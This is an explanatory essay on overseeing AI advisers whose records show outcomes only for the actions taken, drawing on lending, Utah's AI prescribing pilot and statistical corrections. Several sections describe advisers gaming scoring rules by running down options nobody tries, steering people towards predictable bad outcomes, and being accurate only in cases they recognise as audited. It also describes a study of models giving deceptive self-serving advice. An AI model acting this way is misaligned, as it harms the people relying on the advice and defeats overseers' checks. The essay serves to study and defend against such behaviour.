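# Overseeing AI advice when only the recommendations acted upon are checked

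## What a record of followed advice leaves out

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action, or forecasts what each available action would lead to, and leaves the choice to a decision maker, such as a loan officer, a doctor, a caseworker or a whole agency. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems at work in criminal justice, health care, education, employment and finance. According to the paper, most of these systems come with benchmarks of predictive accuracy but no mechanism that holds them to account for good outcomes once in use.

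To oversee an adviser, organisations keep a record of past cases, with the advice, the decisions and the outcomes. The record includes outcomes only for the actions that somebody took. If the adviser recommends against a loan and the bank refuses it, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. An adviser can therefore have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about the actions it advised against. If its reward depends on the record, it may even gain by being wrong about them. Overseers need a way to hold an adviser to account for its claims about actions that nobody then takes.

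### One case, one outcome

A bank might use an AI adviser to assess loan applications. For each application, the adviser forecasts the chance of repayment and recommends approval or refusal. A loan officer reads the recommendation and decides. If the officer approves the loan, the bank learns over the next few years whether the applicant repays.

Before the officer decides, there are two possible futures for this applicant, one with the loan and one without. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, meaning what would happen in a given case if a given action were taken, whether or not anyone takes it. If *Y*(1) is the outcome under approval, *Y*(0) is the outcome under refusal, and *A* is the action the officer chooses, the record contains only *Y*(*A*). The action the officer passed over is an untried option, and its potential outcome stays unknown because nobody can repeat the same case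 with the other decision.

The officer can override the advice by deciding against it. Overrides can be very common. In one job-placement pilot that Liu and colleagues mention, caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations. An action the adviser opposed usually enters the record through an override, but the outcomes of overrides can be hard to generalize from. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that people often decide on information the algorithm lacks, as when a physician has a fresh test result that is missing from the medical records. An officer who overrides a recommended refusal may have noticed something good about that applicant. If so, the applicant's repayment is poor evidence about the other people the adviser would have refused.

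Data have selective labels when past decisions determined which cases have a known outcome. (In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict.) The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose main example is bail, where a judge must release a defendant before the court can see whether they fail to return.

How selective the labels are depends on the propensity, which is the probability that the decision maker takes a given action in a given case, written *P*(*A* = *a* | *X* = *x*), where *x* stands for the facts in the file. If a bank approves 2 in every 100 applicants with thin credit histories, their propensity of approval is 0.02, and the bank slowly collects outcomes for them. If it approves none, the propensity is zero and it will never collect any. The overlap condition rules this out by requiring every action of interest to have a propensity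 above zero in every kind of case. If the adviser applies a fixed cutoff and the bank always follows the advice, each kind of applicant has a propensity of either one or zero, so overlap fails for every kind of applicant.

(The outcomes that do arrive can have faults of their own. Guerdan and colleagues discuss models that predict the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. That problem would remain even if every outcome were visible.)

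### Three kinds of feedback

Some advisers work under full feedback, where the decision maker eventually learns what each available action would have led to. For example, someone who ignores a tip to buy a share can still look up its price a year later. The same is true of any prediction about a fact that the decision doesn't affect, such as the nutritional content of a meal.

Hospital sepsis alarms come fairly close to full feedback and show its value. Sepsis, a life-threatening condition, can become apparent in a patient whether or not an alarm has sounded. Outside evaluators could therefore count the cases that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed, whereas a lender cannot make an equivalent count. Liu and colleagues report that the model failed to identify 67% of the patients with sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

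In other settings, feedback arrives only for the chosen action. A doctor who prescribes one of two drugs sees how the patient does on it but never learns how that patient would have done on the other. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine that pays out only on the lever somebody pulls. Evidence about both drugs still builds up as long as doctors prescribe both to similar patients.

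Feedback in lending is one-sided, because a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. Refusing more applicants doesn't help it learn whether its refusals were right. Hiring works much the same way, and so do tax audits, since a tax office doesn't find out what, if anything, was wrong with a return it skips.

Advice can turn one of these last two settings into the other. If an adviser steers every patient away from one of the two drugs and the doctors go along, the hospital stops getting results for that drug and ends up in the lender's position.

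### Two lenders with the same record

An invented example shows what a lender's records leave out. Lender A and Lender B each have 1,000 applicants, and each follows its own AI adviser in every case. Each approves 300 applicants, of whom 270 repay. The lenders differ only in the 700 applicants each refuses. Of these, 70 would have repaid Lender A, while 420 would have repaid Lender B.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Known from the record? |
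|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who repaid | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | Yes |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 70 of 700 (10%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | No |
| Cases in which the advice was right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | No |
| Good borrowers who got a loan | 270 of 340 (79%) | 270 of 690 (39%) | No |
| Bad borrowers who got a loan | 30 of 660 (5%) | 30 of 310 (10%) | No |

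The advice counts as right when the adviser recommends a loan to someone who would repay it or a refusal to someone who would not. (That Lender A gets 90% on this measure as well as on repayment is a coincidence.)

The two records are identical, so nobody can tell the lenders apart from the records alone. The records can still be used to measure success among the actions taken, which here means the repayment rate on approved loans, the money lost on defaults, and whether approved applicants with a forecast of 95% repaid about 95% of the time. They can't be used to measure anything that depends on the refused applicants, including overall accuracy and the number of missed opportunities.

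Let *g* be the number of refused applicants who would have repaid. The adviser was right about the 270 who repaid and the 700 − *g* refused applicants who would have defaulted, so its accuracy is (970 − *g*)/1,000. The share of good borrowers it found is 270/(270 + *g*). Based on the record, *g* could be anything from 0 to 700, so accuracy could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, and the share of good borrowers found could be anywhere from 28% to 100%.

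Even the 90% repayment rate, which the record does include, is easy to misread. If the lenders had picked their borrowers at random, about 34% would have repaid at Lender A and about 69% at Lender B, so the same 90% reflects considerably more skill at Lender A than at Lender B. The rate also doesn't help a manager decide whether to approve 400 people next year, because the extra 100 would come from the group with no outcomes.

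More loans approved under the same rule would not narrow the range for overall accuracy, because the range does not come from having too few cases. If each lender grew a hundredfold and approved 30,000 applicants, the margin of error on the repayment rate would shrink from about 3.4 percentage points either way to about 0.3, but the range for overall accuracy would still be 27% to 97%. Loans to some of the refused applicants would narrow it. If each lender had made 50 loans to people drawn at random from its refusals, about 5 would have repaid at Lender A and about 30 at Lender B, which would have made the difference between the lenders clear.

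### How retraining can entrench the error

Developers retrain AI advisers. Liu and colleagues depict this as a loop in which the database of earlier decisions and outcomes feeds the next predictive model, which then informs the next decisions.

Suppose 500 of the 700 people Lender B refused are self-employed, and 350 of those 500 (70%) would have repaid. The lender approves anyone whose forecast chance of repaying is at least 60%, but its adviser wrongly gives self-employed applicants a 40% chance. No self-employed applicant gets a loan, so when the developers retrain the adviser on the year's repayments, the new data include no self-employed borrowers and so no evidence against the 40% forecast.

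If the adviser instead forecasts a 70% repayment rate for a group whose true rate is 40%, the lender approves them, most of them default, and retraining on those defaults corrects the next version's forecast. When a forecast is too pessimistic, the lender rejects the applicants, so there is no repayment data to correct it. Over several rounds of retraining, the mistakes that remain will therefore tend to be undue pessimism about people the lender never approved.

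The error does not have to last. A retrained model has to produce some forecast for the self-employed, and it will extrapolate from the borrowers it has data on. If self-employed people resemble salaried ones in the ways that matter for repayment, the new forecast may exceed 60%, and the lender will then start lending to them and collecting evidence. But this depends on luck. If the new forecast is below the cutoff, the cycle repeats, and the lender cannot tell from its record which of the two outcomes has occurred.

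The problem gets worse if refusals are recorded as failures to repay, because the next model then trains on 500 self-employed "failures" and its repayment forecast for self-employed applicants drops towards zero. An officer who sees a 90% repayment rate also has good reason to trust the adviser and override it less often, and fewer overrides leave even less evidence about the applicants the adviser would refuse.

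### A current case: prescribing in Utah

The same question came up in medicine in October 2026. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with physician review in three stages. The app uses a questionnaire and a face scan to produce a treatment plan that includes a prescription "if appropriate", so it can also decide not to prescribe.

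The company's account of the review, as given in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), runs as follows. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, of up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews "every case" afterwards. After that a physician reviews a 10% sample of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To move up a stage the company must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a somewhat different timetable, with daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample in the last.)

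It is unclear from these accounts whether physicians also check the decisions not to prescribe. "Every case" in the middle stage might include patients who got nothing, and the review of escalations would catch some patients whom the app passes on to a clinician. But neither outlet mentions a check on plain refusals, and the routine review in the opening and final stages is a review of prescriptions. What the state has made public is no more explicit. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, said the company's monthly reports cover "the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the oversight methods in the company's own proposal, which is attached as a schedule,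 so a firm answer would have to come from the detailed terms.

If the 95% target covers prescriptions only, it is like the lenders' repayment rate, and an app could meet it more easily by turning away any patient physicians might disagree about. The same doubt applies to the company's figure, quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's treatment recommendations. The stakes in this pilot are admittedly low, since it covers topical treatments for non-severe acne and patients can message a physician at any time.

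Utah has asked for more in another case, that of an AI that renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly counts of the requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with each kind of decision. Checking denials as well as acceptances is about the simplest fix available, and Lender B could have used it. In Utah's version, a physician's opinion substitutes for an outcome, because nobody sees how a patient would have fared on a renewal that the AI denied.

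### The blind spot and its exploitation

An adviser with no improper aims can still leave this gap in the record. Lender B's adviser may have given its best forecasts throughout. But an adviser rewarded on the basis of the record can sometimes do better by misdescribing an option so that nobody tries it. Neither an honest mistake nor a profitable falsehood about a refused applicant appears in the record, yet the two call for different remedies. Finding out more about the untried options may be enough to address honest mistakes, whereas an adviser that gains from the gap may also change its advice in response to the remedy.

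The least disruptive proposal uses statistics to estimate, from the existing record, what the untried options would have led to. Another gives decision makers the advice in some cases and withholds it in others, at random, so that evaluators can compare the results. A bolder plan has the decision maker occasionally act against the advice, also at random, so that some of the options the adviser opposed are tried. Forecasting theorists have looked for ways to reward forecasters so that they gain nothing from a false forecast about an untried option. It may also be possible to train an adviser to have no stake in what happens after it gives its advice. Where outcomes come too late or not at all, people or other AI systems can judge the advice on its reasoning. All of these schemes depend to some degree on what the adviser knows, especially on whether it can tell which cases someone will check.

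## How an adviser can gain from options nobody tries

Forecasting researchers have long used scoring rules, formulas that reward a forecast according to the observed outcome, to encourage honesty. One common version, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores ln 0.7, about −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, about −1.20, if it stays dry. The best possible score is zero, which a forecaster gets by giving a 100% chance to the outcome that occurs.

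If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% brings an expected score of −0.61, while reporting 90% brings −0.76 and reporting 50% brings −0.69. Whatever the forecaster believes, an honest forecast is the only one that maximizes the expected score, which makes the score strictly proper. A score can be proper without being strictly proper. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) notes that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper, since a lie gains nothing, but gives the expert no incentive to be accurate.

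Under a strictly proper scoring rule, honesty earns a forecaster the best expected score if the forecaster can't influence the event. That score still depends on the event, and is −0.69 for a fair coin toss but about −0.20 for an event with a 95% chance. A weather forecaster can't choose an easier day to forecast, but an adviser can do something similar, because its advice affects which action people take and therefore which of its forecasts can be scored. Advice is supposed to influence the decision, but it can also influence the data used to pay the adviser. *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a 2026 paper on paying language models for advice, treats this second influence as dangerous unless the payment scheme allows for it. If outcomes are seen only for the action taken, advice that influences the decision also influences the payment data.

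### Running down the better option

The standard example comes from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates it. It has two possible actions, which could be prescribing drug A or drug B. Drug A works for 50% of patients like the one being treated, and drug B for 25%. The adviser knows this and gives the doctor a forecast for each drug. The doctor prescribes the drug with the higher forecast, and the hospital pays the adviser the logarithmic score on that drug's outcome.

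| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Drug prescribed | Adviser's expected score | Patient's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | −0.69 | 50% |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | −0.56 | 25% |
| 50% (true) | 51% (false) | B | −0.70 | 25% |

The first two rows are Othman and Sandholm's case. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the adviser's score, because the patient never takes A. It also leads the doctor to choose B, which usually fails, so its outcome is easier to forecast. The patient's chance of success halves, but the adviser's record looks perfect because B works 25% of the time, as forecast.

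The third row, which is not in their example, shows why the lie is about A. Overstating how well patients do on B would also change the prescription, but the hospital sees how they actually do on B, and the penalty for exaggerating outweighs the gain from the switch. So false forecasts that benefit the adviser will tend to be too pessimistic and to concern options that people then avoid. Honest mistakes of this kind also persist through retraining, which makes them hard to tell from lies that benefit the adviser.

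The adviser doesn't always gain this way. With two possible outcomes, the expected score of an honest forecast is higher the further the true chance is from 50%. Steering the doctor towards the worse of two drugs therefore raises the adviser's expected score only if the drugs' success rates add up to less than 100%. If the drugs worked for 90% and 60% of patients, the adviser's expected score would be −0.33 for honesty and −0.67 for steering. The exploit is mainly a danger when the options are unlikely to work. It also requires that the doctor has no better information about A. The lie can be small, since a forecast of 24% would work as well as 20%. Changing the formula doesn't help much. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve the problem for a decision maker who always takes the best-looking option.

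Chen and colleagues give a second example, in which the adviser earns money by improving on an existing forecast. Some prediction markets work this way, with each trader replacing the last forecast with a new one and being paid the difference between the two forecasts' scores. In the example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

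An honest trader would lower the solar forecast to 1/3. The company would then choose wind, and the trader would earn nothing because they had added nothing to the wind forecast. But the trader can lower the solar forecast and also claim that wind has no chance. Solar then looks better, at 1/3 against zero, so the company invests in it.

The market in this example uses the quadratic score, or Brier score. A forecast's score is twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. The trader's solar forecast of 1/3 scores 1/9 if the investment makes a profit and 7/9 if it makes a loss. By the trader's own beliefs, its expected score is 5/9, compared with 1/3 for the old forecast of 2/3. The trader therefore expects to earn 2/9 by lying, while the company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to about 33%.

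The trader in this story knows that the market overrates solar, but can profit from knowing it only if the company goes ahead with solar. Lying about wind loses the trader no money because the market voids all bets on the action not taken, as the economist Robin Hanson suggested when he proposed such markets in 1999. In a busy market, a later trader might correct the wind forecast. A decision maker's only AI adviser is always in the position of the last trader, because nobody comes after it to correct its forecasts.

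### Recommending what is easy to predict

A decision maker could ask for one recommendation, with a forecast of what will happen if people follow it, instead of a forecast for every option. The adviser then makes no forecasts for the rejected options, so it can't misreport them. But if its pay depends on the accuracy of the one forecast it makes, it can gain by recommending the option whose outcome is easiest to predict, even when another option is better.

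Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with the Brier score in *Decision Scoring Rules*. Suppose the best action has *m* equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. An honest forecast for the best action gives each outcome a probability of 1/*m* and scores 2/*m* − *m*(1/*m*²) = 1/*m*. An honest forecast for the bad action scores 1. For example, a firm might be deciding whether to launch a product whose sales are equally likely to fall in any of ten bands, or to shelve it and certainly sell nothing. The adviser would score 0.1 for recommending the launch and 1 for recommending shelving it.

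Every forecast in this example is true, so checking forecasts against outcomes would never expose the bad advice. The firm does see the results of what it chooses, and a run of accurately forecast failures might make a manager suspicious, although the manager still wouldn't know how the launches would have gone. Often there's no conflict between giving good advice and forecasting accurately, because a well-understood treatment may be both the most effective and the most predictable.

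Hudson describes an extreme version, in which a powerful AI system pushes the world towards whatever is easiest to forecast, and remarks that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one." The lending adviser is a much less extreme case, but the incentive is the same.

### Saying no when a yes could go wrong

A lender's adviser can protect its record most easily by recommending refusal, since only a bad loan can count against it. Economists studied the human version of this problem long before AI advisers existed, using models of managers and experts who care about looking competent.

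Holmstrom (1999, first written in 1982) considers a manager who proposes investments and whose future pay depends on how talented others think he is. A successful project raises their opinion of him and a failed one lowers it. These effects cancel out on average, because rational observers can't expect their own opinion to move in a particular direction. Investing therefore only makes his future pay less certain. If he dislikes risk, he does better to report that he found no worthwhile project, and the firm can't disprove it.

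Holmstrom also shows that a manager who doesn't mind risk may refuse every project. Suppose only the manager knows how promising a project is. If it fails, observers judge him as if it had been a typical project among those worth backing. That judgment is too harsh if the project was barely worth backing, because such projects are more likely to fail, so he turns them down. Observers then come to expect stronger projects, which makes the next-weakest ones too dangerous to propose. In Holmstrom's example, the only stable result is that the manager never invests.

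Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, apply similar reasoning to an expert who recommends either a safe or a risky option. If the client takes the safe option, nobody learns anything and the expert's reputation stays where it was. The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

loss / (gain + bonus + loss)

where the loss is what a visible failure costs the expert, the gain is what a visible success brings in reputation, and the bonus is any extra payment for success.

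Suppose a lending adviser loses four times as much from a default as it gains from a repaid loan. Without a bonus, the adviser's bar is 4/(1 + 0 + 4), or 80%. If the lender wants to approve anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying, the adviser will wrongly oppose everyone between 60% and 80%. A bonus of about 1.7 would lower the bar to 60%. A bonus of 5 would lower it to 40%, and the adviser would start recommending loans that the lender doesn't want. So the lender has to know how much the adviser would lose from a default before it can set the right bonus.

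Advisers can also set a higher bar for recommending risky options as they become more respected. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this happens if failures become more damaging at high reputations and successes don't become valuable enough to compensate. The most respected experts then recommend risky options less often but succeed more often when they do, so someone who looked only at their success rate would mistake the extra caution for extra skill. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, find a similar result in a related model, and add that the effect can disappear or reverse without such an assumption.

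Other economists doubt that concern for reputation leads people to reject projects. *Managerial career concerns and investments in information* (Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor, 2001) models managers who still choose the right projects but spend too much on evaluating them beforehand. *On the bad reputation of reputational concerns* (Visser, Swank and Suurmond, 2004) finds that such concerns can even be good for society, because capable people work harder to become informed. Less capable people may take unconventional decisions to look clever, whether or not rejecting a project is a safe choice for them.

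Ying Chen's *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* (2015) contrasts most sharply with Holmstrom. In Chen's model, the agent privately knows how able she is, and a talented agent is more likely to succeed with a risky project. Choosing the safe project therefore suggests low ability and hurts the agent's reputation, so she takes too many risks.

An AI model has no career, but its developer can lose a contract over a poor record, and a bank can replace one version of a model with another. Whether this leads to too many refusals probably depends on how overseers judge refusals. If they treat them as neutral, caution is the adviser's safest policy, but if they see frequent refusals as a sign of a weak adviser, the pressure may be to approve more. Overseers can at least see the refusal rate, so an adviser that opposed every application would soon attract attention.

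### Being accurate only where someone checks

Overseers can also investigate some cases themselves, and they may not need to investigate many. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets out when misreporting stops being worthwhile. Let *V* be what the adviser gains if a misleading report gets through, *L* the penalty if someone detects it, and *p* the probability of detection. If misleading and honest reports cost the same to prepare, misreporting doesn't pay as long as

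*p*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *V*.

When the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough.

But *p* has to be the probability of detection in the case at hand, as the adviser estimates it. Suppose a bank audits one case in ten and its adviser can recognize which ones, as language models sometimes recognize tests. The probability of detection is then high in the audited cases and zero in the others, where no penalty can deter a lie. The adviser could be accurate in the audited cases and misleading in the rest, and the audits would find nothing wrong.

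With one-sided feedback, the adviser doesn't need to guess which advice will go untested, since a lender that always follows the advice never tests a refusal. If the lender instead overrode 2% of recommended refusals, and each of those loans were certain to reveal a lie, the penalty would still have to be 49 times the gain to deter lying. In practice it would have to be larger, because one repaid loan is weak evidence that a forecast of 40% was false.

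*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds the same weakness in audits of explanations. A language model reports how much each factor influenced its answer. Auditors can't check every factor, so they concentrate on the ones the model described as important, and they deduct points for any gap between the reported and the measured influence. Even an honest report loses a little to sampling error, but a model that reports that no factor mattered prompts no audits and loses no points.

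Auditors can offer the model a bonus for each factor it reports, so that it no longer gains by omitting them. The paper shows that the model can then gain by overstating the influence of factors that had none. A lender that paid its adviser for every approval would run a similar risk, because the adviser could gain by recommending unsuitable borrowers.

### How an AI could come to do this without instructions

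A good objection to all of these worries as they apply to AI is that developers usually train forecasting models on past cases, in which the decisions are already final. A low forecast for someone who applied for a loan in 2019 can't change whether the bank approved that person. The model can improve its score only by being more accurate about the loans the bank made. Its forecasts for the people the bank refused might be unreliable, but distorting them wouldn't improve its score.

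Hudson asks how a model could still come to steer decisions if nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts, and identifies four routes:

- The model may search through possible forecasts and choose between them by the score it expects. It could then discover the advantage of a false forecast by itself.
- Developers or markets may select among models. Developers sometimes train a population of models and keep the best performers, and competition between companies can have a similar effect.
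- A model trained only on historical data may generalize badly. Aiming for accuracy and aiming for a high score lead to the same forecasts on past cases, but they can lead to different ones when the model knows that its forecasts affect what happens.
- Developers may one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training, the usual method, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the score.

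Selection seems the likeliest of these to affect ordinary advisers, since it needs nothing unusual inside the model. Suppose a bank tries out ten versions of an adviser and keeps the one with the best average score on approved loans. The versions will differ by chance in which applicants they underrate. One that wrongly writes off people with a 65% chance of repaying will be left with borrowers who are easier to forecast, so its average will go up. The bank could easily pick that version without anyone intending it to steer. (Choosing by total profit would be safer, because turning away profitable borrowers costs the bank money.)

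Some evidence about search comes from models that reason in text before they answer. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) put four such models in situations where they could gain by deceiving someone, without asking them to do so. In one situation, the model was a financial adviser on commission. The product with the highest commission had the lowest expected return and the highest volatility, so it was plainly the worst for the client. In another, the model was a guide who could see a whole maze and earned money for each instruction given to an explorer with only a local view. The guide could earn more by avoiding the shortest path, and the explorer would not see the route the guide had rejected.

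All four models sometimes gave the self-serving advice, but the study can't show how often they would normally do so, because the researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. They resampled the models' reasoning from many points to see where it turned towards deception. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive answers contained a sentence that raised the probability of a deceptive ending by more than 30 percentage points. This suggests that models can work out during their reasoning that bad advice would benefit them. But the models were fairly small, and the scenario they were given included the incentive, so the study doesn't show that rewarding an adviser on its record would produce the same behaviour.

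Hudson tested the training question more directly, in a toy setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker favoured the actions with the best forecasts, and the training process let the model benefit from its influence on the choice. Its forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but its forecasts across all the actions eventually got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. The problem reinforced itself, because the less accurate the forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by preventing the decision maker from choosing it.

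Hudson then took a model that had already learned to steer and removed the part of the training signal that passed through the decision. This change, which is similar to training on past data alone, reduced the steering, as the objection implies. But pretraining models on historical data made no major difference to the experiments' results. So a model that starts out honest on past cases could still learn to steer if its developers then train it by reinforcement learning on live results, where its reward depends on both the accuracy of its forecast and the action people choose.

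## Correcting the existing record by statistics

The mildest remedy changes no decisions and tries to learn more from the existing record. Its supporters point out that people rarely apply one rule for long. Loan officers override advice, some branches are stricter than others, and banks loosen their criteria in good years. Two applicants with nearly identical files may therefore have received different decisions, and whether the one who got the loan repaid it is evidence about whether the other would have. A bank with years of such decisions has thousands of small accidental experiments, which it can analyse without lending to anyone it would rather refuse. The adviser also can't have influenced any decisions made before it was introduced.

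Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, treats this inconsistency as useful. In Cowgill's model of hiring, erratic human decisions act like experiments in the training data, so an algorithm can learn from them where people's usual judgments were wrong. If the decisions were too consistent, the algorithm copies the human bias or makes it worse. How much an overseer can learn from an old record depends on how much the decisions varied and why they varied.

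### Patients whom nobody biopsied

Medical statisticians have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. To measure how good a screening test is, they compare its results with a definitive check such as a biopsy. But doctors seldom biopsy people who test negative, so most of the cancers the test misses never enter the record. Statisticians call the resulting distortion "verification bias".

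In an invented example, a test flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Doctors biopsy all 100 and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 45 of the 900 unflagged patients and find one cancer. The test caught 50 of the 51 recorded cancers, so its sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) appears to be 98%.

In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. In the unflagged group, one in 45 of the biopsied patients had cancer, which suggests 20 cancers among all 900. By that estimate, the test caught 50 of about 70 cancers, a sensitivity of 71%.

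| | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 |

The same correction lowers the test's estimated false positive rate from 50 of 94 among biopsied patients without cancer to about 50 of 930 among all patients without cancer.

A lender can use overrides in the same way. The applicants its adviser opposed are like the unflagged patients, and the few who got loans anyway are like the 45 who had biopsies.

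The correction assumes that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group. Suppose doctors chose the 45 for biopsy because they had a family history of cancer. The other 855 would then have a lower cancer rate than 1 in 45, and the test's true sensitivity would be above 71%. If the record includes family history, statisticians can apply the correction separately to patients with and without it. If it doesn't, they can't tell from the record that the 71% estimate is too low.

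The estimate is also imprecise because so few patients had biopsies. One cancer in 45 biopsies is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with anything from 1 to about 106 cancers among the 900, so the sensitivity could be as low as 32%. More biopsies would narrow that range, but the estimate would still be biased if doctors kept choosing unusual patients.

### Giving more weight to rare cases

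Real files contain far more than a single flag. Evaluators handle this by estimating each case's propensity and then giving more weight to the outcomes that were unlikely to be seen. In the cancer example, an unflagged patient's propensity of biopsy was 45/900, or 5%, so each biopsied patient stands for 20 patients. This is called inverse-propensity weighting. To estimate the share of a bank's applicants who would repay if it approved everyone, the formula is

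(1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ / *p*(*x*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of applicants, including those the bank refused, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the propensity of approval for an applicant with file *x*ᵢ. The sum covers only approved applicants, and *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the applicant repaid and 0 if not. An evaluator who wants to know how many good borrowers the adviser would have turned away can add up the same weighted outcomes for just the applicants it opposed.

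The formula needs correct propensities, and a small error in a small propensity can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants with thin credit histories, approves 20 of them at random, and 12 repay. With the correct propensity of 2%, each borrower counts for 50 applicants and the estimated repayment rate is 60%. If the evaluator mistakenly uses 4%, each borrower counts for 25 and the estimate falls to 30%. Even with the correct propensity, one more repayment would raise the estimate by five percentage points.

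The doubly robust estimator gives some protection against such errors. It starts with a model's forecast for every applicant, *m*(*x*ᵢ), and then corrects the average forecast using the weighted errors the model made on approved applicants:

(1/*n*) [ Σ *m*(*x*ᵢ) + Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)) / *p*(*x*ᵢ) ]

The first sum covers all applicants and the second only approved ones. If the model forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone in the thin-history group, it predicts 10 repayments from the 20 borrowers, but 12 repay. With the correct propensity, the two extra repayments count for 100 applicants, which raises the estimate from 500 to 600 in 1,000.

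| Propensity used | Model's forecast | Inverse-propensity estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 60% (correct) | 60% | 60% |
| 2% (correct) | 50% (wrong) | 60% | 60% |
| 4% (wrong) | 60% (correct) | 30% | 60% |
| 4% (wrong) | 50% (wrong) | 30% | 55% |

The doubly robust estimate is right if either the propensities or the forecasts are right. (In a single uniform group like this one, a plain average of the 20 outcomes would do just as well. Evaluators need the formulas when they combine many kinds of applicants with different propensities.)

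Neither formula can do anything for a group with a propensity of zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, a 2018 paper by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels even if the file includes everything relevant. (Where experts all reject a certain kind of case, the paper suggests using their agreement in place of the missing outcomes.)

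Both formulas also assume that, among people with the same file, those who got a loan are no different from those who didn't. *Triage Score* (2026) argues that this assumption holds for its bail data because the researchers have all the information the judges had when they decided, including the affidavits describing each arrest. Few lenders have a record of everything their loan officers knew when they decided.

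Even with complete files, the formulas require identical cases that were decided differently. They work if the difference came from chance, such as which judge was on duty or how full the jail was. An automated lender sees only the file, so it almost completely satisfies the assumption that no outside information influenced its decisions. But if it applies one fixed cutoff, it treats identical cases the same way, leaving no overlap between the cases it approved and those it rejected. These methods work best on records from decision makers who saw only the file and still decided inconsistently.

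### Starting from the most lenient judge

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses these differences in a method called contraction. It compares an algorithm with human judges even if the judges know things that are missing from the data. With invented numbers, it works like this:

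1. Find the most lenient judge. Judge L releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of the 900 fail to appear in court.
2. Rank those 900 by the algorithm's forecast of their risk.
3. Choose a stricter judge for comparison. Judge S releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 110 of the 700 fail to appear.
4. Detain the riskiest of L's 900 on paper until L's release rate matches S's. Here the algorithm detains another 200, leaving 700.
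5. Count the failures among those 700. If there are 80, the algorithm has beaten Judge S, who had 110 failures at the same release rate.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because L released all 900 people. It also doesn't matter whether S noticed something useful in the courtroom, because S's results already include any benefit from it. The comparison is fair as long as the two judges saw similar defendants, which random assignment ensures. A bank could do the same with loan officers who differ in how often they override the adviser, if it assigned applicants to them at random.

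The main limitation is that nobody knows how the 100 people L detained would have behaved if released. Contraction tests an arrangement in which L decides first and the algorithm then detains more people, but an algorithm working alone would probably release some of those 100. At a bank, contraction could show whether the adviser picks out the bad risks among people the most generous officer approved, but it can't test the adviser on applicants whom every officer refused. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) make the related criticism that the method returns a single number where the data allow a range. Contraction also uses the outcomes of only one judge's defendants, so the sample may be small.

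### The New York bail study

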